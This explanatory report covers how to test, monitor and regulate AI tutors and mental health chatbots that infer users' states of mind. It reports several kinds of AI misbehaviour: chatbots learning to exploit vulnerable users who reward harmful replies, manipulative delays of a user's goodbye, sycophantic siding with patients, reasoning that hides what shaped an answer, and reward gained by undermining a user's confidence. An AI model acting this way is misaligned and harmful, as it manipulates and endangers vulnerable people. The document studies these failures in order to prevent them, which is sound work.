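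Even an accurate alert can do harm, because a pupil who finds out that the tutor reported her may feel spied on and stop confiding in anyone. To test the third claim, researchers could randomly assign pupils to a tutor that acts on moderate signs of distress or to one that ignores them, while keeping emergency alerts in both. They would compare how soon distressed pupils got help and how well all the pupils did in a test without the tutor. Adak and colleagues' evidence ladder showed that few studies of AI tutors have measured real students' learning.

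For the fourth claim, the school has to decide which groups to check. The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* offers a template for arguing that a mental health technology is fair. Under the template, developers consider disadvantages such as poor housing or a lack of social support, as well as the groups that equality law protects. For the tutor, the school could check pupils in care and pupils still learning English, whose short, plain messages might look calm.

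### Why average scores are weak evidence

Harm to a small group barely affects an average. Suppose that 2% of pupils are vulnerable, and that an update raises the share of safe replies from 95% to 97% for other pupils but lowers it from 90% to 40% for vulnerable ones. The average rises from 94.9% to 95.9%. A developer watching only the average would release the update, although it makes unsafe replies to vulnerable pupils six times as common.

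A small test may not include any vulnerable people. If 2% of people are vulnerable, the probability that a random sample of *n* people includes none is 0.98ⁿ. A test therefore needs at least 149 people for a 95% chance of including at least one. A pilot with two classes of 30 would have about a 30% chance of including none.

A test also needs far more than one vulnerable user. If a system harmed 5% of vulnerable users, the probability that it would harm none of *n* such users would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 59. A developer who tests the system on 59 vulnerable users and finds no harm can therefore be 95% confident that it harms fewer than 5% of vulnerable users. If it harms one person during the test, the developer needs 93 people in total, with no others harmed, to reach the same conclusion.

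If vulnerable people make up 2% of the population, a random sample needs about 2,950 people to include 59 of them on average, and about 3,600 to have a 95% chance of including at least 59. A 5% limit on the failure rate is also lenient if the harm is a missed warning of suicide. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires testing 299 vulnerable people without a failure.

No single school could produce this evidence. Even if the tutor worked perfectly for all 20 distressed pupils in the example, the true rate of harm could be as high as 14%. Schools would have to pool their results, and the developer would have to repeat the test after any major change to the model.

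Recruiting vulnerable people directly cuts the sample needed from thousands to dozens, though it requires clinical supervision and careful consent. It also works only for vulnerabilities that the researchers thought of. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, the chatbot singled out users who liked red, a group that no list of vulnerable people would have included, because they happened to be the ones who rewarded harmful replies.

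### Changing only the apparent user

A cheaper test keeps the request fixed and changes only what the earlier conversation suggests about the person making it. The tester might send the tutor "Can you just give me the answer?" after two conversations that differ only in that one pupil has mentioned not sleeping for days. A language model's replies vary from one run to the next, so the tester has to repeat both versions many times. About 200 runs of each give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of good replies from 90% to 80%. Doing that many runs would be impractical with real pupils but costs little with software.

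When Zhong and colleagues used this design with Claude, the user's identity almost never appeared in Claude's reasoning, even when it affected the answers. Testers should therefore compare the replies rather than rely on a model's explanation of them.

Some differences in how a system treats users are appropriate, so testers need to list beforehand which ones they want. For example, a tutor should offer help to a pupil who hasn't slept, but give that pupil the same marks as a rested one for the same work. Without such a list, a developer could explain away any difference as sensitivity to the user's needs.

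The test can miss manipulation that affects everyone equally. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot used the same sentence on everyone in a group to delay their leaving, so changing the apparent user would not have exposed the manipulation. The test can also miss cues that testers did not think to vary, or that have an effect only in combination.

### Simulated students and patients

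Developers often test AI tutors on language models that play students, because they can simulate as many students as they need without putting real children at risk. The results apply to real students only if the simulated ones learn and make mistakes in similar ways.

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested this with seven language models. Each model played a student who had given a wrong answer, such as 63 for 82 minus 25, the result of always taking the smaller digit from the larger. The model then received one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the error, misaligned feedback addressed a different one, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. If *F* is the proportion of students who then give the right answer, the score is:

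selective flip score = *F*(targeted) − ½ × [*F*(misaligned) + *F*(generic)]

A student who changes her answer only when the feedback addresses her misconception scores 1, and one who responds to all feedback in the same way scores 0. These are some of the results on arithmetic problems:

| Model playing the student | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
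| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The simulated students abandoned their mistakes almost regardless of what the teacher told them. A tutor tested on them would seem to teach well even if it misdiagnosed every pupil. More capable models were generally worse at simulating students, apparently because they could solve the problem again once they knew the answer was wrong.

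Do and colleagues can be criticised for telling the models only the wrong answer and not the misconception behind it. But in another version the models first explained how they had reached the answer, and the stronger ones often described the intended misconception well, then dropped it as soon as they received feedback. Real students may correct a careless slip after hearing only that they are wrong, so a perfect score may not be realistic. Further training raised one small model's score by 0.555 on these arithmetic problems, but by only 0.25 on a second set.

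A stricter check is to compare simulated people with real ones. In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how particular people would respond to such things as news reports and other people's problems. The model first inferred what the person believed, felt and wanted, then wrote the response. In a study with 111 participants, 55.9% rated its response as mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, compared with 45.0% for the best alternative. On a larger set of responses from real people, the model averaged only 13.2 points out of 100 for matching what those people had expressed. The model was small, and none of the tasks involved therapy. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a plausible simulated patient is an accurate one.

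### Long conversations with vulnerable users

Tests of mental health chatbots increasingly use whole conversations, because replies that seem harmless individually can reinforce an illness as they accumulate. *MHSafeEval* (2026) criticises earlier tests for recording which harms occur but not how they develop. Its simulated clients bring their own ways of coping and beliefs to the session, such as a conviction that they are unlovable.

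*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations with 30 simulated users, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis, depression or insecure attachment, and one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or help with something risky. Another model rated the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

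Replies were rated most concerning when the simulated users had psychosis or mania, and they became more concerning as conversations went on. Simulated users with the same six aims but no mental health problem received less concerning replies, which suggests that a chatbot's results with healthy volunteers are a poor guide to how it will treat patients. Newer versions usually did better than older ones, though Grok was an exception.

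The model playing the user had instructions to provoke failures, and it ended the conversation once it succeeded or after ten turns. The test therefore shows what can go wrong but not how often it does in ordinary use. The scores also depended on which models played the users and did the rating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average, 1.02, with Claude models in both roles, but its average rose to 1.9 with GPT-5 in both. That was still better than any other chatbot's average in the main test.

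Weilnhammer and colleagues also asked 27 clinicians to rate some of the replies. The correlation between the automated ratings and a clinician's was 0.49, compared with only 0.41 between two clinicians. The automated rater was about as good as another clinician, which makes it useful for comparing chatbots. But when clinicians disagree this much, a single rating is weak evidence that a particular reply was safe.

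### What the laboratories' own tests measure

AI tutors sold to schools are usually built on models from large companies. These companies publish system cards, which report safety tests done before release, and a tutor's developer might want to cite these cards in a safety case.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported a test of manipulation by Claude Mythos 5.1. A version with reduced safety training ran simulated social media campaigns to discourage voters or inflame social divisions, and its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. Both scores were within the range for Anthropic's higher level of manipulation risk, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The model had come close to the maximum the test could measure, and Claude had also played the people it was trying to influence, so the test could not show whether a real person would come to trust the model or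 keep a changed belief. The fully trained model refused to run the campaigns.

Even a reassuring result would be weak evidence that the tutor is safe, because the test measures how well a model can help someone deceive the public. The school needs to know whether the tutor has learned to flatter unhappy pupils without anyone asking it to.

Companies' tests of user wellbeing are closer to what a school needs, but their results may not apply to other products. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. It addressed the problem largely by changing the instructions that the model receives on claude.ai, its website. A tutor built directly on the model would not receive those instructions, so its developer would have to write and test similar ones.

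OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* introduced tests for emotional reliance and mental health that check whether replies break the company's rules, so a reply can pass without helping the user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, according to automated scoring. A developer would still need to know whether the failures occurred mainly with one kind of user.

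GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, also responds more safely than its predecessor when the danger comes from the context rather than an explicit request, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. A chatbot needs this skill to recognize the risk when a user mentions losing a job and asks about tall bridges. The overview also reports that the model applies limits for users under 18 more consistently. Both improvements would matter to the school, but they are measured against an earlier model and don't show how often harm occurs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its tests of whether the model behaves as intended does not establish reliability in other settings.

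### Letting people see and correct the estimate

Some safeguards show users what the system has inferred about them. In 2024, Chen, Wu and colleagues built a dashboard that used probes to read a chatbot's estimates of the user, such as age and education, and displayed them beside the conversation. Users could watch the estimates change and could override them to change the chatbot's replies. The 19 participants in a study liked seeing the estimates, felt more in control and found biases in the chatbot's behaviour. The study was too small to show that a dashboard prevents harm.

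A dashboard's accuracy depends on the probes behind it. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on planted cues did much worse on natural conversations, so a dashboard could show a confident estimate that the chatbot is not using. Distress is also a more sensitive subject than age. A pupil who sees "distressed: 80%" might feel exposed, or might lower the figure to avoid a visit to the counsellor. The tutor could instead ask her how she is, which would let her correct a wrong estimate without putting a number on her feelings.

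Educational researchers have for longer tested a related idea, the open learner model, which shows students the software's estimate of what they know, often as bars for different skills. In 2017, Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven tested one with 302 pupils in two classroom experiments on solving equations. Pupils who could see the model learned more in the smaller experiment, but in the larger one they did so only if they also shared control over which problems to practise. Seeing an estimate may therefore help most when students can act on it. These results concern estimates of skill, which pupils can check by trying another problem, and may not apply to estimates of mood.

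### Removing the incentive to change the user

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a way to change what a system gains from influencing people, in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). The designer first chooses a part of the world that the system should not use as a means to an end, such as a user's confidence. An ordinary system earns a reward that depends on its action *a* and on the state of mind that the action produces, *S*(*a*). The alternative calculates the reward as if the user's state of mind were the one that a harmless default action, *a*₀, would have produced:

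ordinary reward: *R*(*a*, *S*(*a*))

path-specific reward: *R*(*a*, *S*(*a*₀))

In the earlier example, a chatbot scored 7.6 over ten conversations by undermining a user's confidence and 6.0 by being honest, because her reliance on it raised her later ratings. With honesty as the default action, the new calculation leaves out the effect of that reliance and counts each of the nine later conversations at 0.6, the rating for honesty. Undermining her now scores 0.4 for the first conversation and 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 for the rest, a total of 5.8, which is less than the 6.0 for honesty.

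The method removes the incentive to change the user, but the user may still change as a side effect. It also requires predicting how she would have rated later conversations if her confidence had stayed intact, which nobody can observe. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated the idea in simulations, not with chatbots and real users.

An AI tutor has to change its pupils' minds, so its designers could not exclude every effect on them from its reward. They would want to reward gains in knowledge and exclude gains from dependence, although the two can be hard to separate when a pupil returns because the lessons are good. The method also does not protect people from weaknesses they already have, since a user who wants flattery will reward it before the chatbot has changed her.

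### Memory and referral

Limiting what a system remembers is simpler. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, models often agreed with users more when they had a stored profile, so removing the profile might reduce this. But a chatbot that forgets everything could miss a danger that a patient mentioned last week. As a compromise, the tutor could keep estimates of mathematical skill all year and delete estimates of distress after a few days, unless the counsellor has opened a case. Researchers would still need to test this, because early deletion could hide a slow decline over a term.

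The US company Grow Therapy has tried referral to a human on a larger scale. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that the company's patients use between therapy sessions. Three of the paper's five authors work for the company. While one language model writes the coach's reply, another checks the patient's message for signs of danger such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or violence at home. If the danger seems serious, the system pauses the conversation, shows the number of a crisis line and notifies the therapist, who decides whether the patient can use the coach again.

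This kind of referral depends on a detector, which can do harm by missing real danger or by raising false alarms. Clinicians at Grow Therapy found that the system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily. The company adjusted the threshold, and Scult and colleagues report that this reduced false alarms without making the system worse at detecting real danger.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with another mental health chatbot, using an automated judge to flag those that needed closer review. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in every flagged case of suicide risk that clinicians confirmed. In flagged conversations about self-injury without suicidal intent, it had failed to do so only three times. These results are encouraging, but the audit would not have counted warning signs that both the chatbot and the judge missed.

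The school would also need someone to receive the alerts, including in the evening, when pupils do homework. An alert the counsellor first sees the next morning does not protect a pupil who is in danger that night. The safety case should therefore cover staffing as well as software.

### Monitoring after release

Scult and colleagues argue that having a clinician approve every message would fail. People struggle to stay alert for rare events for more than about 30 minutes, and mistakes become rarer as the system improves. Grow Therapy instead has a language model score every conversation, and clinicians review a selection. They look most often at safety alerts, low-scoring conversations and unusually long ones, and they also review a random sample of those that raised no concern.

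The reviews found that when patients described conflicts with other people, the coach tended to take their side instead of helping them consider their own part. The company had tested for sycophancy before release, but this had not prevented the problem, which is good evidence that work on a safety case must continue after launch.

Some of the company's other measures could hide such a problem. In 61.9% of conversations, the patient's language became more positive or hopeful by the end, and in 64.9% the patient expressed more motivation or readiness to act. But a coach that flattered people could produce the same changes, and there was no comparison with patients who talked to someone else or simply waited.

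The random sample is essential because it is the only part of the review that reliably includes conversations the automated checks wrongly passed. It has to be large to find rare failures. If one in 1,000 unflagged conversations contained a missed crisis, a sample of 100 would have about a 10% chance of including one. Reviewers would need to sample 2,995 conversations for a 95% chance. A single school could not review that many, so the developer would need to combine samples from many schools, with strict limits on who could read them.

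Some harms appear only outside the conversation, such as when a pupil stops seeing friends or a patient stops taking medication. Dohnány and colleagues propose a central service where users, teachers and therapists could report harm from chatbots, modelled on the UK's Yellow Card scheme for side effects of medicines. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, describes its work on reporting harm from digital products in *Digital mental health technology*. Such reports can reveal a new kind of harm, but they cannot show how common it is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

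Monitoring protects people only if someone has the authority to act on it. Before the tutor launches, the school and the developer should agree on what would make them switch off the distress detector, such as a single missed disclosure of self-harm or a month in which nine out of ten alerts were false. They should also agree on who decides and how pupils will get help while the detector is off.

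## What do the law and professional rules allow?

A school that uses a distress detector holds a guess about each pupil's state of mind, and a therapy chatbot may hold months of guesses about what a patient fears. These guesses can harm people if they leak, if a company sells them, or if an employer or insurer acts on them. Privacy law developed mainly around facts that people provide, such as a name or a diagnosis, and it gives weaker protection to what a machine infers.

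### What ordinary text gives away

In 2024, Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users, without their names, and asked for attributes such as age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its first three about 95% of the time. In one example, a writer complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", which points to Melbourne. The researchers took the correct answers from human readers' guesses about the same profiles, so part of this accuracy is GPT-4's agreement with those readers.

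GPT-4 is now obsolete, but researchers still use the test. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adapts its prompt to study defences. *InferPriv* (2026) looks at a newer risk, that an AI assistant will reveal something private when it writes a message for its user. A second model sees only the message and makes at most three guesses about the user. An illness that led the user to ask for a lift would count as private, but the request itself wouldn't. Such work is still rare, making up only 5.8% of published research according to *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models.

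Mental-health records have already leaked. A hacker copied the files of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, and in 2020 threatened to publish their therapists' notes unless they paid. Companies can also misuse records they hold lawfully. The US Federal Trade Commission accused BetterHelp, an online therapy service, of promising users privacy and then passing their e-mail addresses and answers to health questions to Facebook, Snapchat and other advertisers. BetterHelp agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million, without admitting wrongdoing. A stored user model would make either kind of incident worse, because it may contain things the patient never told anyone, some of which may be false.

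### Does consent cover what a machine infers?

A patient who lets a chatbot store her messages doesn't know what it will infer from them. In *Beyond PII* (2025), 240 Americans judged what a model could infer from short texts, and they did only a little better than chance. When they rewrote the texts to prevent the inference, they succeeded 28% of the time. The patient's consent also covers models that do not exist yet, since a company that keeps her messages can analyse them again with a better one.

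European data protection law deals with part of this problem by requiring consent to be specific and informed and by giving health data extra protection. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to sensitive facts that someone could deduce. The case concerned a declaration of private interests that the head of a publicly funded Lithuanian body had failed to file. The court reasoned that publishing such a declaration online could reveal someone's sexual orientation by naming their partner. A year later, in a case involving Meta, the court added that the revealed information need not be correct. A chatbot's estimate that a user is depressed is therefore probably health data in the EU even when it is wrong.

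A clinic could seek consent to the inference itself, for example by asking a patient whether the chatbot may estimate from her messages how low she feels and show the estimate to her therapist. Consent works less well in a school, because a pupil can hardly refuse a tutor that the whole class has to use.

### What the European Union bans

The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since 2 February 2025, and three of the bans are relevant to systems that model a person's mind.

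The ban on harmful manipulation applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must also seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A chatbot that encourages a gambler to steal medicine might meet the harm condition, but a companion app that uses guilt to delay a goodbye by a minute probably would not. The ban covers techniques that distort behaviour by aim or by effect, so a company cannot defend itself just by showing that nobody wanted the result. Lawyers can still argue over whether a technique that a chatbot learned in training is "purposefully" manipulative.

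A separate ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. It would protect a child, and probably someone whose depression amounts to a disability. It is less clear whether the ban would protect an adult whose only vulnerability is loneliness, or people like the simulated users whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to exploit because they depended on its approval.

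The third ban is on inferring people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, interpret the exception narrowly. A system that looks for depression or burnout among pupils does not qualify, even if it is meant to help them. The guidelines also limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour such as facial expressions, voice or typing rhythm. The ban therefore does not cover inferring emotion from the words someone writes.

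### Two tutors and a clinic

The Act allows systems it classes as high-risk, but their makers must manage risks, keep records, test accuracy and allow for human oversight. In education, these include systems that evaluate what students have learned, even if the results only guide the next lesson. Euronews (2025) gives exam marking as an example. Medical software counts as high-risk if the EU's device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it generally does for software that guides diagnosis or treatment.

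These duties were due to start in August 2026, or a year later for medical devices and other regulated products, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Cooley, a law firm, the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the new deadlines for high-risk systems in 2027 and 2028. The Omnibus kept the existing bans and added two, on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Both new bans start on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

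The table applies the rules to four systems.

| System | Status in the EU | Date |
|---|---|---|
| School tutor that infers knowledge from answers | Allowed, but probably high-risk | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| School tutor that infers boredom from faces | Banned | Since 2 February 2025 |
| School tutor that infers distress from typed messages | Probably outside the emotion ban; high-risk if it also evaluates learning | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
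| Chatbot sold as a treatment for depression | Allowed as a medical device, and high-risk if it needs outside assessment | High-risk duties from 2 August 2028 |

The first tutor could be a simple Bayesian knowledge tracing system. The Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list that do only minor or preparatory work, but not if they profile individuals. A running estimate of one pupil's mastery looks very much like a profile.

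The tutor with the camera would be illegal even if its guesses were accurate and used only to offer a break. But the ban applies to institutions, so an adult learning Spanish at home could still choose an app that infers her emotions from her face. The app would count as high-risk, and its provider would have to tell her about the emotion recognition.

The third tutor may hold the same information about a pupil as the second, or more sensitive information. If it listened to her instead of reading her messages, the emotion ban would apply, because the voice is biometric. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) tests whether language models that process audio can infer private attributes from the voice alone. The legal distinction makes sense as a way to stop constant surveillance of faces and voices, which pupils can't easily control, but less sense as a way to protect their thoughts, since a pupil may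 reveal far more of them in writing than in her expression.

### American rules on medical devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), which covers a meeting of the agency's advisers on 6 November 2025, defines digital mental health devices as products "intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat, or prevent a psychiatric condition". A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression fits this definition. The same chatbot, sold as a way to reflect on your day, may count as a wellness product, which the FDA mostly leaves alone if the risk is low. The law firm AGG, in its account of the meeting, *Paranoid Android*, expects future policy to depend on how the FDA distinguishes medical products from wellness products.

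The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI by the time of the meeting, but none for mental health conditions, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025) confirms that no generative tool for mental health had approval in December 2025. The advisers discussed what evidence such a device would need and how to monitor it after release, but the FDA's background paper for them was explicitly neither draft nor final guidance. Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* reports that most AI tools for mental health are on sale without FDA regulation.

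### State laws on AI therapy

American states have moved faster. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as of 10 November 2026. The rules it counts as bans differ considerably, as *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) shows. Moen, who read the statutes for an app company, also includes Utah, which permits and regulates such chatbots.

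| State | Main rule | Highest fine per violation |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Nobody may offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it | $10,000 |
| Nevada | No AI may claim to be a therapist or be "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care | $15,000 |
| Tennessee | Nobody may advertise an AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell what users type | $2,500 |

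The Illinois law, in force since August 2025, also bars licensed clinicians from letting AI make therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic conversations or "detect emotions or mental states". This comes close to a ban on machine theory of mind in therapy. A therapist could not use a system like PUMA to estimate whether a client is ready to change, even as a second opinion. Read literally, the rule might also cover software that estimates a patient's mistrust from a trust game, if a court counted the software as AI.

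California nearly enacted a milder version. Its bill SB 903 would have let AI detect mental states if a licensed professional reviewed and approved the result, according to CalMatters' summary. The Senate passed the final bill 40–0 and the Assembly passed it 74–1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903*. California does forbid AI systems from implying that they hold a health care licence (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026).

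### Companion chatbots and the federal government

California has gone further with companion chatbots. Its law SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to AI that can sustain a relationship with a user over repeated conversations. Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI and have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Users harmed when a company breaks the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, as Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) explains.

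On 10 September 2026 the governor signed a stricter law for users under 18. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. According to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026), companies must arrange independent safety audits and take steps to stop chatbots from encouraging children to depend on them for emotional support. The law also limits children by default to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day on companion chatbots. The rule on dependence is unusual because it addresses how the chatbot treats the child as well as what it tells her. Auditors will need a way to measure whether a chatbot encourages dependence, and one candidate is De Freitas and colleagues' test of how apps respond when a user says goodbye.

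No federal statute covers AI therapy. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states in 2026, and technology companies complain about having to follow so many different rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national law to override many of them, though not those on child safety. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but the exception for child safety makes California's protections for children look safer from federal challenge than a law like the one in Illinois, which mainly concerns adults. In late September 2026, as California's governor was deciding which bills to sign, heads of AI companies met the president to endorse self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave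 of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

### School districts

The two largest American school districts both restricted AI on 2 September 2026. New York City banned student-facing AI up to eighth grade, when pupils are about 13, and limited older students to approved tools. Los Angeles imposed a one-year moratorium on generative AI on its devices for about 378,000 students. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, reports that New York had proposed much looser rules in March and withdrawn them after protests from parents. Its ban affects nearly 600,000 pupils, or two-thirds of the total, according to Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*

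These restrictions depend on the technology a tool uses, not on what it infers about the pupil. An older maths program that tracks mastery without a language model may stay in Los Angeles classrooms, while a chatbot that explains fractions and stores nothing must be removed. Pupils can still use a chatbot on their own phones at home, where no teacher sees the conversation. A coalition of New York teachers, parents and students that supports the ban complains that the policy has no measures for evaluating tools. Without them, the city will find it hard to decide in a year which tools to allow again.

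Nevada's law is more specific and forbids schools from using AI as a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. An AI tutor that detects a pupil's distress and alerts a human counsellor might comply, but one that tries to comfort the pupil itself would be less likely to.

### Britain and the psychologists' profession

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA, published guidance in 2025 on when a digital mental health product is a medical device. It depends on what the maker intends the product to do and on how much the software does. An app that displays a leaflet about anxiety is not a device, but one that assesses a user's symptoms and chooses a treatment probably is. As in the United States, a company that makes no medical claims for its product may not have to follow the medical device rules.

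In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association advised people not to use chatbots and wellness apps in place of care from a qualified professional, and asked clinicians to find out whether their patients use them. It also called for safeguards against unhealthy dependence and special protection for children. In separate guidance, the association tells practising psychologists to obtain informed consent before using AI and to remain responsible for clinical decisions. A psychologist who ignores this guidance may have to answer to a licensing board, but the association has no power over the companies that make the chatbots.

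### What falls between the rules

Many people who seek support from AI use a general chatbot that nobody sells as a therapist. Medical-device rules depend on the maker's stated purpose, so they mostly miss this use. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records the chair saying at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available tools. Nevada's phrase "specifically programmed" leaves out general chatbots. Some platforms also let users create their own characters. CalMatters' *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (2026) describes one called "Psychologist", which claims expertise in empathy and replies to anxious messages with reassurance.

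California's definition of a companion chatbot avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on what the system can do. A general chatbot with memory can sustain a relationship even if its maker doesn't advertise one.

The laws also treat text inconsistently. The EU's emotion ban stops schools from using cameras to read pupils' emotions, but it doesn't cover analysis of what pupils write. The Illinois law covers text as well, but only when a clinician uses the system. Neither law protects a pupil in Illinois whose maths tutor estimates her mood from her messages.

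Responsibility for harm is harder to settle. If the school's AI tutor fails to report a pupil who has hinted at suicide, the model's developer might blame the company that built the tutor, which might blame the school for not reading the tutor's alerts. According to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025), California no longer lets AI developers and users defend civil cases by arguing that the AI acted on its own. But the family would still have to prove that the failure caused the harm, and the company would hold the tutor's user model, which might show that the tutor had detected the danger.

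Courts have given little guidance so far. After a 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide, his mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a platform for chatbot characters. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in 2025, but the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was responsible. New EU product liability rules will cover products sold after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and allow claims for medically recognised damage to psychological health, which should make it easier to sue over a harmful chatbot.

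### Should the rules be stricter?

Supporters of stricter rules point out that patients cannot inspect a chatbot the way a licensing board examines a therapist. Users also often miss flattery and misjudge what a model can infer about them. State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 903, argued that AI can be a professional's tool but "cannot be the professional itself", according to his office. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) mentions cases in which chatbots that claimed to give therapeutic advice led to "tragic outcomes", though the committee also blames an overburdened care system for sending people to chatbots.

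Opponents worry about people who cannot get a therapist. Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, a law firm, notes that 57.8 million American adults have a diagnosed mental illness and that many cannot get good treatment. For someone with no prospect of a therapist, it is fair to compare a chatbot with no help at all, and chatbots have reduced depressive symptoms in that comparison. There is a similar dispute over educational technology. When California considered a much stricter bill on children's chatbots in 2025, the industry argued that it would also take away AI tutors and programs that detect early signs of dyslexia, according to WIND's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*. The governor vetoed that bill too, partly because its restrictions were so broad.

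A ban on therapy apps could also push people towards products with fewer safeguards. If an app with crisis procedures and clinical supervision leaves a state, some of its users will find a therapist and some will stop seeking help, but others will take the same problems to a general chatbot that the ban does not cover.

Another drawback of bans on inferring mental states is that a chatbot cannot respond to suicidal thoughts without detecting them. California requires companion chatbots to respond to such thoughts, while Illinois forbids clinicians to let AI detect mental states. A rule about how a system may use its estimates of mental states would avoid this conflict. It could allow a chatbot to use signs of despair to call for help, but forbid the company to use them to sell a subscription or keep the user talking. Such a rule is harder to enforce than a ban because an inspector would need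 access to the system, not just its advertising.

Nobody has yet shown whether the strict state laws reduce harm or mainly reduce access. Because the states adopted them at different times, researchers could compare Illinois with neighbouring states before and after August 2025, looking at how many people used therapy apps, general chatbots, human therapists and emergency psychiatric care.
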